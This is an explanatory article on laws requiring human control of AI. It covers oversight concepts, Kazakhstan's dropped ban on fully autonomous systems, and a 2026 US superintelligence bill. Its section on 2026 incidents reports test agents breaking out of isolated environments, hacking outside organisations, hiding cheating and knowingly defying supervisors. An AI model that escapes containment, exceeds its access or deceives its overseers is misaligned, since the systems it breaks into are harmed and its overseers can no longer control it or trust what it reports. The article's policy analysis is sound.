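# Laws that ban fully autonomous AI or require human control

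## What autonomy, human oversight and legal personhood mean in law

Laws on human control of artificial intelligence are meant to keep people in charge of decisions that machines could make alone. Some bills would ban systems that act without human control, and some statutes say that no AI system can be a legal person. Many more rules require someone to oversee a system or to make certain decisions personally. Drafters take their terms from engineering, philosophy and the older law of persons, and the same word can mean different things in different texts.

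The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers only systems that operate with some level of autonomy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat the Act's explanation of this phrase: some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. This standard is low enough for a program that only scores bank payments for fraud to meet it, even if a clerk makes every final decision. "Fully autonomous" refers to the highest level of autonomy, but legal texts differ on what that level is. The phrase may cover a system whose decisions no human makes, no human approves, or no human can correct.

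### Four versions of one decision

A bank refuses a customer's €9,000 payment to a builder because its software rates the payment as probable fraud. How much of the refusal is a human's doing depends on how the bank has arranged the work. The software may only propose refusals, which take effect once a clerk confirms them. It may refuse payments by itself while a clerk watches the list and has a minute to cancel each refusal. An analyst may instead review the week's refusals on Friday, or nobody may review them at all.

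Engineers call the confirming clerk a *human in the loop* and the watching clerk a *human on the loop*. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces this spatial metaphor, which explains little, with a causal test that asks what the process would do without the person. No refusal can be issued without the confirming clerk, so that clerk's act partly constitutes the decision. The watching clerk can only correct refusals, because the process would issue them anyway. Baum and Laux compare the confirming clerk to a gate and the watching clerk to a switch.

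A small design detail can move a system across this line. An influential scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" at level 5 and "the human has a limited time to veto" just one step higher, at level 6. But if the clerk is at lunch, the bank refuses nothing at level 5 and everything the software flags at level 6.

The analyst who reviews refusals on Friday is also on the loop, at a distance. By then the builder may have left, and the analyst can only change how the software treats next week's customers. If the bank held every refusal until the analyst had read it, the same weekly review would count as real-time control with a delay, because Baum and Laux consider whether a person can step in before the decision takes effect, not how long that takes. EU platform law relies heavily on human review after the decision. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional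 lawyers, points out that an algorithm may take down a post and qualified staff get involved only afterwards.

Even where nobody reviews individual refusals, somebody may have set limits beforehand, for instance that the software must never stop a payment to a hospital. Baum and Laux count this as a third, "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, provided the person inspects the results and can revise the limits. Limits that nobody can revise are only part of the system's design. Fewer systems than one might think therefore lack any human involvement, and a ban on systems "without human control" may cover very few systems or a great many, depending on whether advance limits count as control.

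### Why a person who approves everything oversees nothing

Suppose the confirming clerk receives 600 proposed refusals in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each, and confirms them all without opening a file. The clerk is in the loop, since every refusal needs the clerk's confirmation, but the customer waits longer for the same result they would have received without any human review.

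*Human oversight* is the supervision of a running AI system by people who can understand it, correct it and stop it. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be prepared for the task, to be able to monitor consciously and intervene, and to do so in order to reduce the risks substantially. On their account, an overseer is always on the loop, because a person whose act completes the decision is part of the process that needs supervising. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition, which counts any human supervision of a system as oversight, typically with authority to influence the system, though its quality can vary.

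The stricter view is awkward for a small bank where only one person understands payments. Baum and Laux accept that the same person may fill both roles, but the clerk is then partly checking his or her own work, so they recommend a second reviewer elsewhere in the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) generalises this into a scheme in which one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another monitors the system's performance over weeks, and a compliance officer checks that the whole arrangement meets its legal duties.

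*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. A clerk who confirms everything may be showing this bias, since laziness is seldom the full explanation. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Reliable systems make the bias worse. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a clerk who checks carefully finds nothing wrong 99 times in 100, and it becomes reasonable to attend to other work. Psychologists call the resulting habit "learned carelessness", and experiments have measured how many errors people miss because of automation bias.

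### The four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who are computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, assume that oversight exists to reduce risk. They conclude from this that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A person overseeing a system needs a working way to cancel its action in time to prevent harm. Managers can remove this power, and so can technical faults. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

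*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognize a risk and how to avert it. A clerk who sees only "risk: 93%" on a screen has almost nothing to judge by. It would help to know the customer's payment history, what data the score is based on, and roughly how a refusal would affect the customer.

The third condition, *self-control*, is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion, drink or tedium can remove it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of subject experts 20 minutes to check 82 student answers graded by an AI model, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and described this approach as ineffective and frustrating. The clerk has such a task every day, while the experts had it for only one session.

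To have *fitting intentions*, the overseer must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the decision affects. These intentions are harder to observe from outside. A clerk who has to write a report on every refusal they cancel, but not on those they confirm, has an incentive to confirm. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but management wanted volume and many employees passed the notices on without proper review.

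The clerk with 600 cases has causal power but little else on this list. That matters for blame as well as safety. Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions together as what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer who lacks one of them cannot fairly be blamed. In practice, the operator nearest the failure often takes the blame anyway, even though the wider organisation produced it. This is usually called a *moral crumple zone*, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) links it especially to human-in-the-loop requirements that amount to rubber-stamping.

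A court cannot tell from the conditions how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing a university admissions tool. They also concede that the EU AI Act has little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, because it regulates what people do more than what they want. This seems a real limit on any oversight duty, since an inspector can test a button but has to infer a motive from targets, workloads and bonus schemes.

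### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

A second body of thought concerns what it takes to keep a whole system, including its designers and users, under human control. Its central phrase, *meaningful human control*, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and has no universally accepted definition, according to the review *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The most developed account is philosophical. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions to derive two necessary conditions for such control.

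The *tracking* condition is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, meaning that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Suppose the bank trained its software on past frauds, most of which sent money to newly opened foreign accounts. The software may score well in tests and still be tracking "new and foreign" instead of "fraudulent", in which case it would also refuse an honest payment to a new foreign account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so failed when it was shown a husky in snow.

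The reasons can be those of designers, managers or legislators rather than the clerk's, so a system may override its operator and remain under meaningful human control. Such control does not make a system good. If the bank deliberately tuned its software to obstruct payments to a competitor, the software would track human reasons very well, and the bank would be plainly culpable.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has argued that a system should track the reasons people really have, whether or not those reasons move them. Veluwenkamp also recognised that if some reasons hold for everybody, tracking them does not single out anyone as the person in control. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that the relevant reasons attach to roles, such as a supervisor's duty to students. This answer works where someone clearly holds such a role, and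 they accept that it restricts the theory to those cases.

The same paper shows why tracking gets harder with an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps without instruction at each one. For example, an agent that manages a professor's mail might decline some meetings every day, each for a sound reason, but after a week have turned away mostly students. Approving every step would remove the benefit of delegating, and reviewing the totals would reveal the pattern too late. Baum and colleagues therefore want the professor to write down the broader commitments in advance and revise them after inspection.

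*Tracing* requires that at least one human who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility. Suppose the engineers who sold the fraud software know that it misjudges large first-time payments, but regard refusals as the bank's business. The bank's fraud manager accepts responsibility for refusals, but believes the software hardly ever errs. Although everyone means well, this leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody can properly answer.

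Neither condition requires a person to be present when the decision is made. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink, and responsibility for a refused payment may likewise trace back to whoever approved the software months before. A clerk who clicks "confirm" adds to this control only if the click changes what the system responds to or the clerk understands the system.

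### Natural and juristic persons

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties. Every human being is a *natural person*. A *juristic person* is an organisation to which the law gives the same capacity in its own name. The usual example is a company, which can own a building, borrow money and be sued, although humans have to sign documents on its behalf. Many statutes use "legal person" to mean only a juristic person, but "legal personhood" usually covers both kinds.

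In the bank example, the customer and the clerk are natural persons and the bank is a juristic person. The software is neither, because in law it is a thing that the bank owns or licenses. It cannot owe the customer compensation because it cannot own anything to pay with. Legislatures created juristic persons for practical reasons, without assuming that companies have minds. A legislature could therefore in principle extend the status to software, and it could also refuse without taking a view on whether machines are conscious.

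Personhood also determines who can perform an oversight duty. A bank can owe the duty, but the EU AI Act requires natural persons to do the overseeing, so the bank must assign people to do it.

### Four legal tools

A legislator who dislikes what happened to the customer's €9,000 has four instruments to choose from.

One is a *ban on a kind of system*. For example, a law could forbid banks to run software that refuses payments with no human control. Inspectors would not have to judge how attentive a clerk is, but the ban's effect would depend on how the law defines the system. If the definition were too loose, a bank could escape the ban by hiring a clerk who confirms 600 cases.

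Another is a *duty on the designer*, in EU terms the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider can build in the cancel button and show the reasons behind a score, but it cannot make the bank employ enough people. That requires a *duty on the user*, or *deployer*, here the bank, which controls training, staffing and the freedom to override. Causal power and epistemic access depend on both firms, since a clerk cannot use a working cancel button if a manager forbids it.

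The remaining tool is a *rule on who answers for harm*. Such a rule may leave the software unchanged and make the bank compensate the customer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that these rules presuppose different degrees of control. Strict liability, which requires no fault, needs only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature can therefore make the bank pay for a refusal that no human understood, but it would struggle to justify convicting the clerk. Statutes that deny AI systems personhood work mainly in this way. They rule out holding the software itself liable, but leave open which human or company is.

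## Kazakhstan's ban on fully autonomous AI, drafted and then dropped

On 5 February 2025 the Mazhilis, the lower house of Kazakhstan's parliament, took up a bill on artificial intelligence that would have prohibited fully autonomous systems. The law that the president signed on 17 November 2025 contains no such ban. The bill and the law also define the highest level of autonomy differently, and a few words in that definition can change what a ban covers.

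### The draft of early 2025

The Parliament of Kazakhstan's official draft, *Жасанды интеллект туралы* ("On Artificial Intelligence"), sorted AI systems into three categories. An *assistant* helps a user, who alone makes the final decision. A *semi-autonomous system* decides automatically within preset parameters, and the person who gave it this limited right can intervene or change the result. A *fully autonomous system* decides regardless of preset parameters and outside its owner's control. Article 18(3) would have prohibited creating fully autonomous systems or releasing them into circulation in Kazakhstan.

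Under this scheme, a bank's fraud software is an assistant if a clerk confirms each refusal, and semi-autonomous if it refuses payments on its own within limits the bank has set. Both would have stayed legal. Press reports made the ban sound much wider. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Introduces AI Regulation Bill to Ensure Human Oversight* (2025) described a complete ban on systems that make decisions without human intervention. Such a ban would have outlawed most spam filters.

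English versions of the draft law differ on what it said about control. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* translates the wording as "not subject to control by the owner", while the law firm GRATA International, in The Legal 500's *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"*, writes of systems that "cannot be controlled". If Tengrinews' translation is right, a system might have become illegal because its owner neglected it. Under GRATA's wording, a system would have had to be uncontrollable to be banned, and it is hard to see who would knowingly sell one.

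### What the signed law requires

The signed law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has been in force since 18 January 2026. Article 17(2) defines three levels of autonomy. At *low autonomy*, the system offers forecasts or options and a person always makes the final choice. At *medium autonomy*, the system decides, but a person can still correct or cancel the decision. At *high autonomy*, correction or cancellation by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible". The law permits such systems in principle and leaves the specifics of creating and operating them to other laws.

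Article 17(3) lists seven prohibited capabilities, among them manipulation that distorts people's behaviour, social scoring, and reading emotions without consent. High autonomy is not on the list. Parliament removed the draft ban on full autonomy, along with a draft ban on identifying people remotely and in real time by their biometric data.

The remaining provisions mostly impose duties on people. Article 8 requires the owner, holder or user of any AI system to ensure continuous control over it at every stage of its life, to an extent that depends on their role. The law does not define control. The Institute of Parliamentarism had criticized this omission in its comments on the draft, *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»* ("Proposals and recommendations on the draft laws"). It argued that owners can tune and monitor a system,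 but ordinary users can only change the settings they have access to. It also argued that running a system in automatic mode without constant control should not in itself count as a violation. The institute advised parliament to make owners' duties depend on the system's level of autonomy, but Article 8 still applies equally to all levels.

The continuous control that Article 8 requires of owners probably means something limited, such as watching the system and being able to switch it off. The owner of a trading program can do both without being able to undo its trades. A stricter reading would bring back the ban, since an owner can hardly have continuous control over a system whose decisions nobody can correct. But Article 17(2) provides for laws on how such systems are operated, which would be pointless if nobody were allowed to operate them.

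Article 18 requires owners and holders to manage risks throughout the system's life and to update their assessment at least once a year. If they find a risk that the system will do something Article 17(3) prohibits, they must act immediately to prevent and limit damage, if necessary by suspending the system or shutting it down. The Mazhilis's version required them only to minimise damage. The Senate added the duty to act immediately and prevent it, according to the transcript of its 23 October sitting (Senate of Kazakhstan's *Қазақстан Республикасы Парламенті Сенатының отырысы* (2025)). The duty to suspend applies only to the prohibited capabilities, so an owner who discovers that an AI agent has begun to take irreversible actions has only the general duty to manage risk.

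Owners also classify their own systems as minimal, medium or high risk, based on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. This is a poor guide to the dangers of autonomy. A firm that could switch off its trading program without inconvenience might call it minimal risk, even if the program could lose the firm's capital in an afternoon while working as designed. The law does not assign anyone to decide a system's level of autonomy. Auditors must look for prohibited capabilities, but high autonomy is not one of them.

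### Penalties

Article 30 provides only that violations carry the liability set by other laws. Parliament changed the code of administrative offences at the same time. Astana Hub's *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence*, a summary of the Mazhilis debate of 14 May 2025, lists two planned offences: failing to label synthetic content, and poor risk management that harms people's health or well-being. Neither would punish someone just for building or running a system that nobody can correct.

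Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), who practise law in Kazakhstan, call the fines "not significant for medium and large businesses" in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* and expect banks and digital platforms to worry more about their reputations. People who suffer damage can claim under the Civil Code, which has no special rules for autonomous systems and normally requires them to prove fault. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider it virtually impossible at present to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault when the harm arises from multi-layered machine learning. The law also does not define a developer, so the firm that decided whether to build a cancel button may be the hardest to hold liable.

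### Five systems under both definitions

The table applies the draft's definition of full autonomy and the law's definition of high autonomy to the same five systems.

| System | Draft: ignores preset parameters and escapes the owner's control | Law: nobody can correct or cancel its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No if it moves mail to a junk folder; yes if it deletes mail unseen |
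| Automatic card block | No | No, because the bank can lift the block |
| Trading program | No, if the firm has set limits on size and loss | Arguable: a completed trade is final, but the firm can trade back |
| AI agent with an email account | No, while the owner can close the account | No for drafts awaiting approval; yes for mail it sends at once |
| Driverless car | No | Yes for emergency braking; no for a route that an operator can change |

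The draft would ban none of the five, partly because of the word "parameters". In machine learning, a model's parameters are the numbers that training has fixed, so no trained model decides regardless of them. The drafters more likely meant limits that a person sets beforehand. The trading program has such limits, for example a maximum daily loss, and the car has speed limits and traffic rules.

The email agent comes closest to falling outside the draft's categories. Its owner may have told it only to keep customers happy, without deciding in advance what it may promise them. It still isn't fully autonomous, because the owner can close the account. But it isn't clearly semi-autonomous either, since a semi-autonomous system has to work within preset parameters. Many AI agents have similarly vague instructions and can be shut off, and the draft had no obvious category for them.

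The draft ban also missed the opposite case. A program could copy itself from computer to computer by a fixed script, so that its author can no longer recall it. The ban would not have covered this program, because it applied only to systems that ignore their preset parameters. The law's definition would cover the program, provided it counts as AI, because nobody can cancel what it does.

The test of whether something is "technically impossible" to cancel is more practical, because an inspector could at least try to cancel it. But the result depends heavily on small design choices. The email agent has low autonomy if it leaves drafts for approval, medium autonomy if it waits a minute before sending, and high autonomy if it sends at once. A spam filter that deletes junk before the user sees it also has high autonomy, as does a driverless car.

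Whether a system falls in the top category also depends on what counts as one decision. Nobody can cancel a car's emergency stop that is over in a second, but a remote operator may be able to send the car home. The trading firm can sell the shares its program has just bought, perhaps at a loss, and call this a correction. An owner who wants to avoid the top category will naturally describe the decision in a way that lets a person intervene.

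The word "completely" also helps such an owner. If a single engineer can reverse card blocks, correction is not completely excluded, even if that engineer is asleep when most blocks happen. But "excluded" seems to cover more than the system's design. If the bank's managers forbid all staff to lift blocks, a court might find that they have excluded correction, even though the system still allows it.

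The law does not say which person must be able to correct or choose. An article on the website of the legal directory Chambers discusses online shops that treat their product recommendations as low autonomy because the customer makes the final choice by clicking. The article calls this a fundamental error because the system decides which products to show, and no employee can approve each display within milliseconds. That argument seems right, since otherwise almost any system could count as an assistant to the people it acts upon.

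Another gap is that both definitions concern control over decisions, whereas people mostly fear effects. Suppose the bank blocks a traveller's card at 11 p.m. and lifts the block twenty minutes later, after a phone call. The decision was reversible, so the system has medium autonomy, but the traveller has missed the last train, which left at 11.10, and the bank cannot undo that. A spam filter that irreversibly deletes an advertisement, however, does no harm. A rule aimed at irreversible effects would have to be based on whether a person can step in before the harm happens, which depends on the speed of the system and the hours of the staff as much as on a cancel button.

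### Why the ban went, and what has followed

The ban had been dropped by 23 October 2025, when a senator presented the law that the Mazhilis had passed and read out the prohibited capabilities. Nobody in parliament seems to have publicly explained the change, so the reasons can only be inferred.

The best clue to why the ban was dropped comes from Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, the Mazhilis deputy who presented the bill. Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control* reports that when the Mazhilis passed it, she said the operation of highly autonomous systems would be "regulated strictly by law" and gave driverless transport as an example that would need rules soon. It would be hard for Kazakhstan to allow driverless cars while banning every system whose decisions nobody can reverse. The ban would have applied to almost nothing on the market under the old definition, but under the new one it could have covered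 driverless cars and some spam filters.

Deputies also worried about driving research away. According to Astana Hub's summary of the May debate, they heard that excessive rigidity in the EU had led to an outflow of research, and that Kazakhstan would closely regulate only high-risk systems. This argument concerned the whole bill and may have had little to do with full autonomy.

The promised law on highly autonomous systems does not appear to have followed by the end of November 2026. The nearest measures cover particular sectors. In October, Время's *В Казахстане утвердили правила применения ИИ на производстве* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan had approved rules for using AI in industry. On 25 November, a bill on AI in healthcare passed its first reading. It would leave doctors responsible for diagnoses and treatment decisions, according to the *AI Regulation* page of The Times of Central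 Asia.

In the meantime, the legal status of highly autonomous systems is uncertain. Smyshlyayeva's remark could mean that nobody may run one until a law allows it, but the wording of Article 17(2) gives this reading little support. It leaves the specifics to other laws and does not make operation conditional on them. Such systems are more likely legal now, subject to the same control and risk management duties as every other AI system.

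### The case for a ban, and the replies

In the same month as the Kazakh bill, four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published a general argument for not building such systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. They place it at the top of a five-level scale, which an email program can illustrate:

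- A *simple processor* produces text, such as a summary of a message, and has no effect on what the program does next.
- A *router* chooses between paths that a person has laid out, for example sending a complaint to sales or to support.
- With a *tool call*, the model picks a function and what to put into it, such as a calendar entry and its date.
- A *multi-step agent* also decides what to do next and whether to continue, but people still determine which functions exist.
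- A *fully autonomous agent* writes new code and runs it, so it can give itself functions that nobody provided.

The argument starts from the observation that people give up some control at each level. The language models inside most agents make mistakes, and these matter more as the system gains control. A simple processor may write a false sentence, but a multi-step agent can act on that sentence and make further errors as a result. Up to the fourth level, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can stop it from communicating with outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes its own code can open security holes that its developers did not foresee. It can also create new processes outside the fixed scope of human-made guardrails.

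Mitchell and colleagues examine how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy and truthfulness. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow, but efficiency and usefulness to the user can grow too. The case for a ban therefore also depends on showing that the final step to full autonomy adds too little benefit to justify the added risk. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance.

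This is the weakest step. In discussing sustainability, they accept that more autonomous systems may find solutions no human foresaw, which looks like a benefit of the freedom they want to withhold. Their evidence is a survey of product descriptions, news reports and earlier research, sorted by values such as sustainability. It gives good reasons to expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy, but it does not measure how much more, or whether risk rises especially steeply at the highest level.

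As a legal test, their definition has one advantage over both Kazakh texts, which is that an inspector can check whether an agent can run code it has written. But the test would pick out an odd group of systems. On this scale the spam filter and the card block are routers, and a driverless car or trading program that never writes code stays below the top level however much damage it can do. An ordinary coding assistant reaches the top level if writing and running a short script is enough. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" would exclude an assistant confined to a sealed test computer, but it raises the same problem as the Kazakh draft, which is how to decide which limits count as preset. Several US bills instead define their bans by dangerous capabilities.

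*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) took the same position a few months later. Most of the objections that Mitchell and colleagues discuss come from supporters of more ambitious AI. Some value fully autonomous agents as a way to understand human intelligence, or hope that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others hold that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, would be fully autonomous by nature. If so, banning full autonomy would also mean giving up artificial general intelligence and its possible help against hunger and climate change.

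Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over a general intelligence if anyone builds one. This assumes that a system can have broad ability without full autonomy, which their opponents deny. The assumption is plausible under Mitchell and colleagues' own definition, since a very capable system could still be barred from running code that nobody has checked. The harder problem is that a developer who removes the check gets a faster system.

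The Institute of Parliamentarism pointed out that people in Kazakhstan can freely use foreign AI platforms, while a Kazakh law binds only those within the country's jurisdiction. It proposed holding anyone who uses, deploys or distributes a foreign system in Kazakhstan responsible for the legality of its results. Without a similar rule, a national ban on full autonomy would mainly restrain domestic developers.

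## US bills against AI beyond human control

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI systems in the United States based on their capabilities, even if people supervise them closely. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

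### What the bill would prohibit

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors had first proposed a lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks before the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system that equals people at most things without surpassing them would be illegal under the summary but probably legal under the later wording. Much also depends on which humans the system is compared with, because a model that outperforms the average adult at most tasks may still be worse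 than a specialist at each of them.

The bill also bans systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. A system with any one of these traits is illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that built it.

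The US bill bans systems that have any of its listed traits, whereas legality under the Kazakh draft depended on whether a system kept to preset limits and whether its owner could control it. An owner could make a system legal under the Kazakh draft by adding a limit or a supervisor. Under the US bill, a model that can break into computers would be illegal even if an engineer approved every command it issued. A bank's fraud software that refuses payments with no human involved would remain legal, because refusing payments is not a listed trait.

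A ban on capabilities is harder to evade by having a clerk approve everything, and inspectors can test for a capability before anyone uses the system. But the tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network can hack, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. The ban also applies regardless of purpose, although a security team could use the same hacking ability to find and fix weaknesses in its own network.

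Sanders nevertheless presents the bill as a measure about control. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes him as warning that an AI smarter than people "could act independently of human control". This treats a system's capability as a proxy for whether people could control it. The link is clear for a system that could disempower humanity, but weaker for one that outperforms people at most tasks, since it might still stop when told to. The sponsors' case rests on the judgement that nobody should build such a system to find out whether it would stop.

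### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach this total in less than twelve days. Training at this scale is easy for a large AI company but usually impossible for a university department.

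The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It has no fixed end date, so a dispute in Congress over the department's budget could prolong it for years. That would give AI companies a strong reason to want the department operating quickly.

Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

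The power to supervise removal is hard to reconcile with the ban on precursor traits. If a chartered company discovers during training that its new model can hack, and keeps the model while engineers try to remove the ability, it possesses a prohibited system. The scheme needs a grace period for companies that report what they find, or companies will have a reason not to look for banned traits.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

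### The incidents of 2026 and the sponsors' reasons

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, whose researchers had argued against fully autonomous agents a year earlier. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents were involved and that they were looking for answers to complete an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

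Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models hacked another company after a configuration error gave the model internet access during testing.

The sponsors cite these events in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach. The incidents clearly support regulating systems before release, because they all happened during testing, before a law limited to products on the market would have applied. They support a ban on capabilities less clearly, because OpenAI's delay in discovering the breach was also a failure of oversight, and stricter monitoring or better isolation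 might have prevented the harm without outlawing the models.

Sanders and Casar also argue that companies have not kept their promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer keep a system safe, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office said on 3 September that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up these commitments. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

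When the sponsors introduced their bill, OpenAI, one of the companies it targets, had voluntarily stopped work. The pause weakens the charge that such promises are empty, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to resume. Casar objects to this arrangement. Roll Call reports that he said commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

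Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

A common argument against a US pause is that China would continue developing AI. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders cites the nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev as a precedent. But the domestic pause would begin immediately, with or without an agreement. How much this would disadvantage the United States depends on how far behind its competitors are and how long the pause lasts, and the bill does not specify the length.

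### Do the traits describe today's systems?

In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen argues that the bill would ban AI models that already exist (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). His best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of traits, though his objection is stronger for some traits than for others.

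*Hacking* is the clearest case. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models broke into real systems, so they had the trait on any ordinary reading.

*Automating or greatly accelerating AI research* is nearly as clear. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors could reply that automating "the process" means all of it, from choosing a research question to training the next model. Even so, a doubling seems enough to count as "greatly accelerating" research.

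The phrase *deceiving humans* covers far more than the sponsors can have wanted. The agents that hid their cheating at OpenAI could deceive humans, but so can any chatbot that can bluff at poker or write a convincing scam email when asked. If the phrase means a capacity to deceive, it describes almost every language model in use. If it means a tendency to deceive developers or safety testers, it describes fewer systems and is much closer to the problem of control.

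*Modifying its own functions* could mean anything from saving a new instruction for later use to retraining the model. Many AI agents can write a small program and use it as a tool, which is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues call full autonomy. Most of these agents would not be covered if the phrase meant only changes to the trained model.

Whether a model provides *help with weapons design* depends on what the user could do without it. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook helps a novice but gives an expert nothing new. The sponsors cite the recent use of AI to create new viruses, which suggests that AI can already help design weapons or soon will, although designing a virus in a laboratory is not the same as building a weapon.

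Schlangen's objection therefore holds for hacking and deception, probably holds for AI research, and depends on interpretation for the rest. The phrase "could lead to" might exempt some systems if a court required proof that a chatbot's bluffing could lead to superintelligence. But the sponsors listed deception because they regard it as a precursor to superintelligence, so a developer could hardly rely on that defence.

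The sponsors may not see this as a flaw for the most capable models, since they want to stop work on those anyway, but it is a problem for smaller systems. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. That is true of the pause, which depends on computing power, but the ban on traits depends on what a system can do, so it appears to cover small models that the pause would not. Because the ban includes possession, it might also apply to a hospital that runs such a model on its own computers.

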